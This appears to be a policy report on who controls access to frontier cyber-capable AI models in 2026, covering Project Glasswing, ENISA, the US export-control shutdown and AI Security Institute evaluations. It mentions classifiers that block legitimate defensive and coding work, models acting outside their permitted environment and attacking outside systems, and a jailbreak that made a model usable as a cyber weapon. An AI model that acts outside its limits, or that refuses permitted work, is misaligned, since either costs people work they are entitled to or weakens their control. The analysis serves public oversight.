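OpenAI moved much faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had already received the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber.

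It is unclear whether the five-month delay did any damage. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that Mythos was no "doomsday" for security and that companies were already fixing flaws with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou, a Commission official, urged governments not to neglect basic protections. Both had some reason to play down a gap they could not close, but Europeans did receive the patches that Glasswing's American members produced. The US government, not Anthropic, caused part of the delay.

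The case for an outside decision-maker rests more on how ENISA's wait ended than on any harm the delay caused. ENISA gained access when Anthropic agreed to it, on terms the two sides had negotiated. The Commission has not said whether its new legal powers or the political pressure made any difference. Having OpenAI as an alternative made the EU less dependent on Anthropic, but OpenAI could also have refused access.

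A European water company can now apply for Defense Access on the same published terms as an American one. But Anthropic still makes judgements that governments would normally make. An October version of Anthropic's guide listed possible grounds for refusal, including the applicant's legal and regulatory environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence services or the police.

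These are sensible worries about a tool that can break into power grids. But to act on them, Anthropic's staff have to estimate whether a particular government would force a utility to open its account. If the estimate is wrong, the utility can reapply to the same company after seven days. A later version of the guide leaves out the list of grounds, so the utility would also have less idea of what to argue.

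### Who may pass on a finding

Glasswing's first agreements barred partners from sharing their findings outside the programme. If a large bank had used Mythos to discover that a common way of setting up a payment system left it open to attack, the contract could have stopped the bank from warning smaller banks with the same set-up.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs a party commission on AI, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no organisation "should be contractually restricted from warning others". On 18 May Anthropic confirmed that it was changing the terms. CNA's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* reports that partners may now share findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. They may also share tools and code that came out of the programme.

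Rep. Gottheimer claimed some of the credit for the change, and his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* presents it as following his letter. But Quartz dates the letter to the same Monday as the announcement, and Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before. Quartz describes pressure from several sides, so he or others may have pressed the company earlier.

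Anthropic defends the confidentiality by saying that its partners asked for it, because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would single them out. Any coordinated disclosure involves some secrecy, and partners must still follow those norms. The company dropped the wider restriction about five weeks after launch, faster than most legislatures could have amended a rule. Quartz reports that American banks with access were already passing findings to community and regional banks without it.

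Partners are now allowed to share their findings but are not required to, so a bank that would rather not admit a weakness can stay silent. The October tiers do not change this. Anthropic's guide allows coordinated disclosure but does not require a customer to warn others who run the same system. A regulator could require such warnings, but some firms might then search less hard for flaws they would have to report.

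Even free sharing of threat information gives outsiders less than they want. Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* reports that leaders of American health systems hoped to join the programme themselves, while some security experts feared that each expansion of access made the tool more likely to reach people who would misuse it.

### No seat for civil society

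Scorah and Petras found no labour union or group that works on holding AI companies to account among the organisations that Anthropic brought together in April. The two founded an alliance of such groups, so they have a stake in the matter. They argue that a model able to cripple hospitals or power supplies raises social and democratic questions that security engineers aren't equipped to answer alone.

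Scorah and Petras also state the obvious reply, that a cybersecurity problem calls for a cybersecurity response. A union, for example, has no operating system to scan. Glasswing did include a nonprofit, the Linux Foundation, because it looks after code. They also admit that their own field is fragmented and short of money, so it is unclear who would speak for it.

Their objection is more convincing if they want a say in the rules, not access to the model. In June Anthropic favoured organisations whose failure could affect more than 100 million people. A patients' group might have argued that a regional hospital network deserves a place because its failures kill people, even if it serves relatively few. Technical expertise can't settle that disagreement. Under the October tiers, nonprofits and universities can apply to use the models but have no part in setting the criteria.

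Elected politicians do not always get the information they ask for either. In August, Representative Casar asked Anthropic about the incidents in which its models had attacked outside systems. According to Rep. Casar's office (2026), the company released none of the logs he had requested and did not fully answer most of his questions, including how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment. This is only the congressman's account, but it does show how much an outsider depends on what the company volunteers when no law compels an answer.

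### When safeguards block the defender

Someone can want strict limits on these models and still object to a company setting them. In Ibrahim's *Switzerland's Open AI Model Could Help Guard The Web*, the digital ethics expert Nathalie Klauser worries more about a handful of firms writing their own rules than about whether models are open or closed. Maxime Stauffer, who directs a policy institute in Geneva, stresses the danger of giving everyone a very powerful capability. A public gatekeeper would address Klauser's worry and could also address Stauffer's. It might not help defenders whose requests the safeguards block.

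Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, faced this problem in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its machines, stole passwords and keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face did not yet know that OpenAI's models were responsible. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events, too many for people to read quickly.

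Hugging Face's staff first gave the log to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left those computers.

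Fortune (2026) also reported the blocked requests, but relied on Hugging Face's account, which does not name the providers or give the wording of the requests. OpenAI confirmed part of that account, saying that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open-source models when the two companies' teams made contact. Hugging Face does not mention applying to a vetted access programme beforehand. It wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and advised defenders to have their own capable model ready before an attack.

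Anthropic's October tiers address much of this objection, because Defense Access covers this kind of work. But even a two-day review is too slow during an attack, so an organisation needs approval beforehand. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work. And under its default data retention rule, a victim without an exemption would have to let Anthropic keep a copy of the attackers' log, including the stolen passwords.

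A state agency using the same classifier would also have blocked Hugging Face. Emergency access for organisations under attack would have helped Hugging Face more than moving the decision to an agency, and either a company or an agency could provide that access.

### Organisations that cannot use what they are offered

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, learned of a critical flaw in its web software in March 2017. A patch existed, the government sent a warning, and staff finished patching within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before the company shut the application down on 30 July. An internal audit had recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of systems years earlier, but Equifax had done neither in time.

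*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) uses the case to describe "trailing-edge organisations", which run old software, understaff security and install patches late. There are many such organisations. The paper cites British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

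Most such firms have escaped serious attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this protection by making each extra attack cheaper and turning published patches into exploits sooner. They build on a model by Garfinkel and Dafoe in which heavy investment by both sides eventually favours the defender. A simple example shows why, and why this result does not hold for a firm that fails to act. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find a random share of them.

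| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's usable flaws if the defender fixes its finds | Attacker's usable flaws if the defender fixes none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |

Better tools help attackers first and later help defenders who fix the flaws in their systems. Defenders who don't fix them become less safe with every improvement, even if they receive a longer list of those flaws.

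Murphy and Stone accept that AI could help even these organisations. A tool that kept a running inventory of machines might well have found Equifax's forgotten application. But every company's network is different, and fitting such a tool to it takes money and staff that trailing-edge firms lack. In August 2025 they wrote that producing fixes was not the main bottleneck, since software makers had met the disclosure deadline for 96.9% of the flaws that Google's researchers reported to them. That no longer holds for open-source projects, where repairs now lag far behind Anthropic's reports. A small hospital may now wait months for a patch and then take months more to install it.

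The companies have tried to make the tools easier to adopt with managed services and usage credits, but neither supplies a technician to take infusion pumps offline at night and update them. Having a public agency approve users would not supply one either. Governments have a reason to pay for such staff, because much of the harm from an attack falls on people who had no say in the victim's security budget. Equifax lost other people's data, and when criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline company in 2021, drivers across the American South rushed to buy petrol. A firm that bears only part of the harm from an attack will spend too little on preventing one. A government can change that by funding security staff or penalising slow patching, whether or not it also decides who may use Mythos.

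## What happened when the US government took the decision?

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government decided who could use Anthropic's strongest models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

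### Influence without an order

The White House had already tried informally to limit access to Mythos. In late April Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had it, and officials objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives security and a shortage of computing power as the reasons. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, David Sacks, who advised the president on AI, and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its rivals. They worried that new users would leave less capacity for the government, whose National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos.

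Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint". About a month later the company added some 150 organisations, twice as many as it had first proposed, so the objection at most delayed the expansion. But the objection exposed a conflict of interest, because a government that uses a scarce tool has a reason to keep others from using it, much as a company has a reason to favour good customers.

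On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes how the White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May, fearing that the order would hurt American competitiveness, and then cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

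1. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order does not allow this process to be read as mandatory licensing. It directs federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for flaws, check the findings and distribute patches.

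Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which concerns the government's own use of AI. Agencies must make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". They must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade a system those staff depend on. The government was thus guarding against a sudden loss of its own access a week before it caused such a loss for everyone else.

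### The shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. The next day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that the testing found too dangerous.

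The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The restriction extended to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. By midnight both models were off worldwide, but Anthropic's older models kept running.

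A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners, American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in negotiations with the company. Fable stayed unavailable until Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored it the next day, while still negotiating with the government over access for Glasswing's foreign members.

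### Why the legal instrument was new

American export law covers "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department usually publishes rules on what needs a licence. To act faster, it can send a single company an "is-informed" letter, privately telling it that certain transactions now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

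Commerce treated the use of Fable from abroad as an export. A chip exporter ships an object to a known buyer, but a Fable user in Toronto only exchanges text with Anthropic's servers, and the model never moves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that took the opposite view of software used through the cloud. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

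For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that giving people access to Fable doesn't release the technology to them, because users never see its weights, design or source code.

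Commerce could answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. The essay compares this to working backwards from a finished program to its source code, which engineers can sometimes do. The rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export, so the possibility of distillation probably doesn't trigger the rule either.

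The letter's geographical reach was also odd, because it applied to Canadians and Germans but cited a rule about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers know of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds, though they accept that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government's legal position. He wrote before the letter became public and thought Commerce might argue that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology if they contain the information needed for a cyberattack. To justify banning harmless answers too, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate them from dangerous ones. But the published letter named the models and did not mention their answers. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an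 Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

### The security case

Rozenshtein relays the government's side as told by Sacks, by then a former White House official. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

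Anthropic disputes how serious the finding was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did not stop attackers from getting the same help elsewhere. Outsiders cannot check either account, because the government presented its evidence verbally, as the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out.

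Officials had good reasons to be cautious on 12 June, when those tests were not yet complete. The warning came from a company that stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly. Fable was three days old, and a broader jailbreak, which Anthropic expected someone to find eventually, would have given the public abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. Customers can also recover from a few weeks without a model, but nobody can take back an exploit that a criminal already has.

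The order nevertheless did not fit that danger well. It barred foreigners, although an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. It also covered Mythos 5, although the reported problem was in Fable's safeguards and only vetted organisations had Mythos. Fear of Chinese access might explain both choices. The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports* relays a claim that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The claim remains unconfirmed, and Anthropic's account of the negotiations deals only with the jailbreak.

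Some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models of similar ability. However, two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That counts against the idea that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic, though Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

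To get Fable back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, although nobody had independently established in public how serious a problem the technique was. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testing centre judged both the old and new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

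### What allies lost

Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The immediate damage to their security was probably small, since Mythos 5 had been out for only three days and older models still worked. The shutdown did more harm to their confidence that they could build defences around an American service.

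The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body on digital policy, responded within three days with *Dependence Day?* (2026). It argues that the risk of a foreign "kill switch" is no longer hypothetical, and that Europe should secure enough computing power for its own developers, attract engineers from abroad and build its own capacity for frontier research.

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, puts more weight on testing. The shutdown showed that Washington could cut short even ENISA's wait for Mythos overnight, without consulting Europe. CEPS wants the EU's AI Office to be able to measure a model's offensive abilities itself instead of relying on the developer's word. The office could then have said in June whether Amazon's finding was serious, but only if it already had access to Fable.

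Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can afford the French approach. The cost of training a leading model rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems. They recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access, with open-weight models as one of several fallbacks. A guarantee could help much sooner than a European frontier model, but its value depends on whether the American government would honour it during a security scare.

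American critics also objected. CEPA, a Washington think tank, said foreign doubts about the United States as a partner were justified and thought the government had overstated the risk. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls need a physical chokepoint, such as a machine that inspectors can trace by its serial number, and that a service reached over the internet has none.

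Amazon found a jailbreak, the government learned of it, and the result was a global recall of a product in which Amazon had invested. The Center for Data Innovation worries that the next companies to find a flaw may share less with the authorities if they expect the same outcome. That would be a serious problem, because a government that wants to decide on access needs companies to report problems early.

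### Would a better procedure have been enough?

In June, the Commerce Department stopped a company's product within hours, over the company's objection, because of a warning from a third party. No company can do that to another firm. Anthropic, for example, can suspend its own customers but can't stop a dangerous release by OpenAI. A government can also apply one rule to every developer and spend public money on access for hospitals that no company would choose, but the US government did neither in June.

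Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging such risks and of remedies in proportion to them. Published criteria would have given the two sides something definite to argue about. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four points, and the June case shows how far it would help:

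| Criterion | Amazon's finding, on Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| How much ability does the jailbreak add beyond existing tools? | Little, since weaker models gave the same results |
| For how many kinds of attack does it work? | Few |
| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | The request was simple, but the flaws were minor |
| How easily can someone find it? | Researchers found it within days of the launch |

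Officials who believed Sacks's account would fill in the first two rows differently. Because a scale cannot settle disputed facts, it needs a tester whom both sides trust and who can report publicly. If the companies write the scale themselves, they also decide how serious a flaw must be before anyone may act.

Earlier notice might have spared most users the shutdown. With a few days' private warning, Anthropic could perhaps have sent all security requests to the older model that already handles requests blocked on Fable, and kept Fable running for everything else while building the new classifier. If Sacks is right, though, the company was warned and refused to act. A written notice with a deadline would at least have left a record of any refusal.

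An exemption for vetted defenders would have been the easiest fix. Glasswing's members had already passed Anthropic's checks, and a jailbreak of Fable gave them nothing they didn't already have through Mythos. Commerce did write such an exemption in its letter of 26 June, but two weeks late and only for American organisations. Extending it to allies would have carried some extra risk, because American officials know less about a power company in Portugal than about one in Ohio, but they could have asked the Portuguese government to vouch for the company.

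None of this would have given the Portuguese company a say. The Commerce Department answers to an American president and Congress, so for most of the world its control is no more public than Anthropic's. Foreign users would need a right to be told the reasons for a decision and a review process negotiated by their own governments. The June procedure didn't offer even Americans reasons or a review.

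### Federal policy since June

In July the White House launched the Gold Eagle Initiative, through which government and industry coordinate the handling of software flaws. A month later, Ondrejka (2026) wrote in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that the initiative had not yet solved the problem of access. He is an executive at Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military, and he acknowledges that his company would benefit from the changes he wants.

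The government finished its voluntary testing framework in August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling it a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it barred developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Such a ban could shut out bodies like the British AI Security Institute. The framework is officially voluntary, but developers saw in June what the government might do to a company that resists.

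On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. These steps may make the models safer, but they do not determine who is allowed to use the models.

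The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, is not currently able to act as the trusted tester. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to two former officials, staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will expose the centre's findings to political pressure. Others hope it will bring the centre more money.

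*AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes two bills in Congress that deal with emergencies. One would require developers to maintain the technical means to slow or shut down their models. The other would give them seven days to report dangerous capabilities and security incidents to the Commerce Department. The second bill would have helped officials in June by creating a regular process for reports like Amazon's.

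In December 2026, the federal government's role in everyday access depends on cooperation with the companies. It can help choose a new model's first users under the June executive order, and it reviews applicants for Anthropic's top tier. The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a rural hospital that was left out could not use the order to challenge that decision.

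## What can public research institutes do with the models they are given?

In June, American officials and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous a jailbreak was, and there was no tester both sides trusted who could settle the question. Two public research institutes specialise in such tests. The UK AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both get access to powerful models, often before release, and measure what harm someone could do with them. Their access is for evaluation only, so neither can pass a model on to, for example, a hospital that wants to check its software.

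### How the institutes obtain models

Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements. No British law obliges a developer to share a model, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that changing this would take legislation. DSIT (2026) still credits the British institute with testing more than 30 advanced models and reaching access agreements with the major developers.

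Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI, the American centre, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the agreements allow CAISI to test models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do research with the developers. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

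Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies may take part in the testing, and some of it can take place in classified facilities. After the administration changed, the government renegotiated the terms of testing in the 2024 agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan.

The British institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's $10 million. HM Treasury promises it another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Farrell (2026) explains in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the institute can also offer technical experts double the usual civil service salary, because the government counts the cost as research spending under its capital budget. In the United States, Jessica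 Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that CAISI lacked the staff and computing power of the big technology companies, as Gold reports in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*.

A tester short of computing power can underestimate a model, because models get further in an attack when they can use more tokens. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the British institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". In its main network test, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the list price of Claude Mythos Preview, that many tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output, so ten attempts would cost between $25,000 and $125,000. A developer could waive the fee, but the tester would then depend on the developer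 for computing power as well as for the model.

### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* six days after Anthropic announced the model. The evaluation covers two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

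Each of those exercises tests one skill, but a real intruder must combine many. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with four sections and about 20 computers. The attacker starts with a connection to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

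Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison also included GPT-5.4 and several older models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further.

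A second simulation, Cooling Tower, represents an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so its failure shows little about its skill with industrial equipment and should not reassure power companies.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did no better on the simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but a newer version of Mythos Preview did better. The institute published the newer version's results in May, and Shah (2026) reports them in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

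| Model | Complete takeovers of The Last Ones | Completions of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

By July, the strongest closed models were succeeding six or seven times in ten, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, while the open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded once. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps.

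Ten attempts are too few to show whether GPT-5.5 was weaker than the April version of Mythos Preview. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, three successes in ten would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The evidence that models improved overall is stronger, because the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview in April, and then to 28.5 for the leading models in July.

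The simulations also leave out much of what protects a real company. They have no active defenders or security software, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack a small, poorly defended network once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The institute plans new simulations with monitoring and staff who respond to attacks, partly because the old ones are becoming too easy to show differences between the best models.

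The AI Security Institute's tests also leave out information needed to decide who should get access. They measured how well the model attacks, but a hospital would want to know how many real flaws it finds in the hospital's own software, how many false alarms it raises and whether its patches work. Some of the institute's other research is more directly useful. It found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, which gives officials a rough idea of how long restricting a closed model can hold attackers back.

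The value of the head start may also change from month to month. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. In February it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and by May Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded even that trend. The institute did not know whether this was a lasting acceleration or a single jump.

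### What the public gets to see

The speed and detail of the Mythos report were unusual. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* found in January that the British institute had published detailed evaluations of only two models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had released results on 22 others without naming them. Testers made 1.8 million attempts to get past those models' safeguards, and some succeeded against each model. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute's first trends report, in December 2025, combined results from more than 30 models.

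Anonymity probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, since a bad result doesn't embarrass them. But a hospital can't use anonymous results to choose between products. They also wouldn't have helped in the June dispute, which was about whether one particular model's safeguards had failed.

The American centre reveals less. Classified tests limit what it can publish, and by November it had stopped publishing its research. The May agreements provide for sharing information within the government and with developers, who may voluntarily improve their products.

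Neither institute licenses models. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* explains that the British body does not approve or ban models. It shares its findings with developers so they can strengthen safeguards before wider release. If a developer disagrees with a finding, the institute can try to persuade the company or warn ministers, but it can't stop the release.

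### Seventeen days without new models

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the British institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the institute's first exclusion from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the exclusion in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had told the institute that only a set of American organisations could use the model.

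Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

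An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. But the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Both can be true if American testers got Astra even earlier. Making allies wait their turn is milder than banning their access, but AI abilities grow within months, so even a short wait can make a test less useful.

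Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain regained access after 17 days. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirming that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, and the White House's reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. He also conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

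Smaller institutes have even less bargaining power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Several of them use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, but it doesn't come with a model to test. If Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5.1 was accurate, institutes in Japan, India, Canada and Singapore had no more access to the model in September than Britain's did. Some companies in India and Japan had reportedly joined Project Glasswing by June, but that didn't give their governments' testers a right to examine the model.

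In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham says he is opening the institute's expertise to other countries. This could spare a small country the cost of building its own team, but it would also make that country depend on the British government, which itself depends on American companies and the White House.

The institutes also answer to politicians at home. On 30 November the British institute published a letter about the risks of AI at Burnham's request, and he used it to argue for an international agreement. Nothing suggests that he softened it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much stronger systems. But a prime minister could also ask the institute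 not to publish something, and it would find it hard to refuse because it is part of a government department.

Financial support also ties the British government to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new British biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory is separate from the AI Security Institute, but the same government would risk losing that support if it imposed access rules the companies disliked.

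### What the European Union can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had powers over general-purpose models that the British and American institutes lack. Four articles of the AI Act matter most:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a model's developer.
- Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model if the documents do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the office is investigating a risk on a European scale. The Commission can ask for access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code.
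- Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and these also apply to a developer that refuses access for an evaluation.

The Act covers models on the European market. In April, lawyers could argue that Mythos Preview wasn't on that market. This has been harder to argue since October, when Anthropic began accepting applications for the Mythos models from European organisations on published terms.

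ENISA's long-negotiated use of Mythos 5 is the clearest case of access since August, but it does not show the powers being used. The terms let ENISA look for flaws for defensive purposes only, and an Article 92 investigation of Anthropic's compliance would need a different kind of permission.

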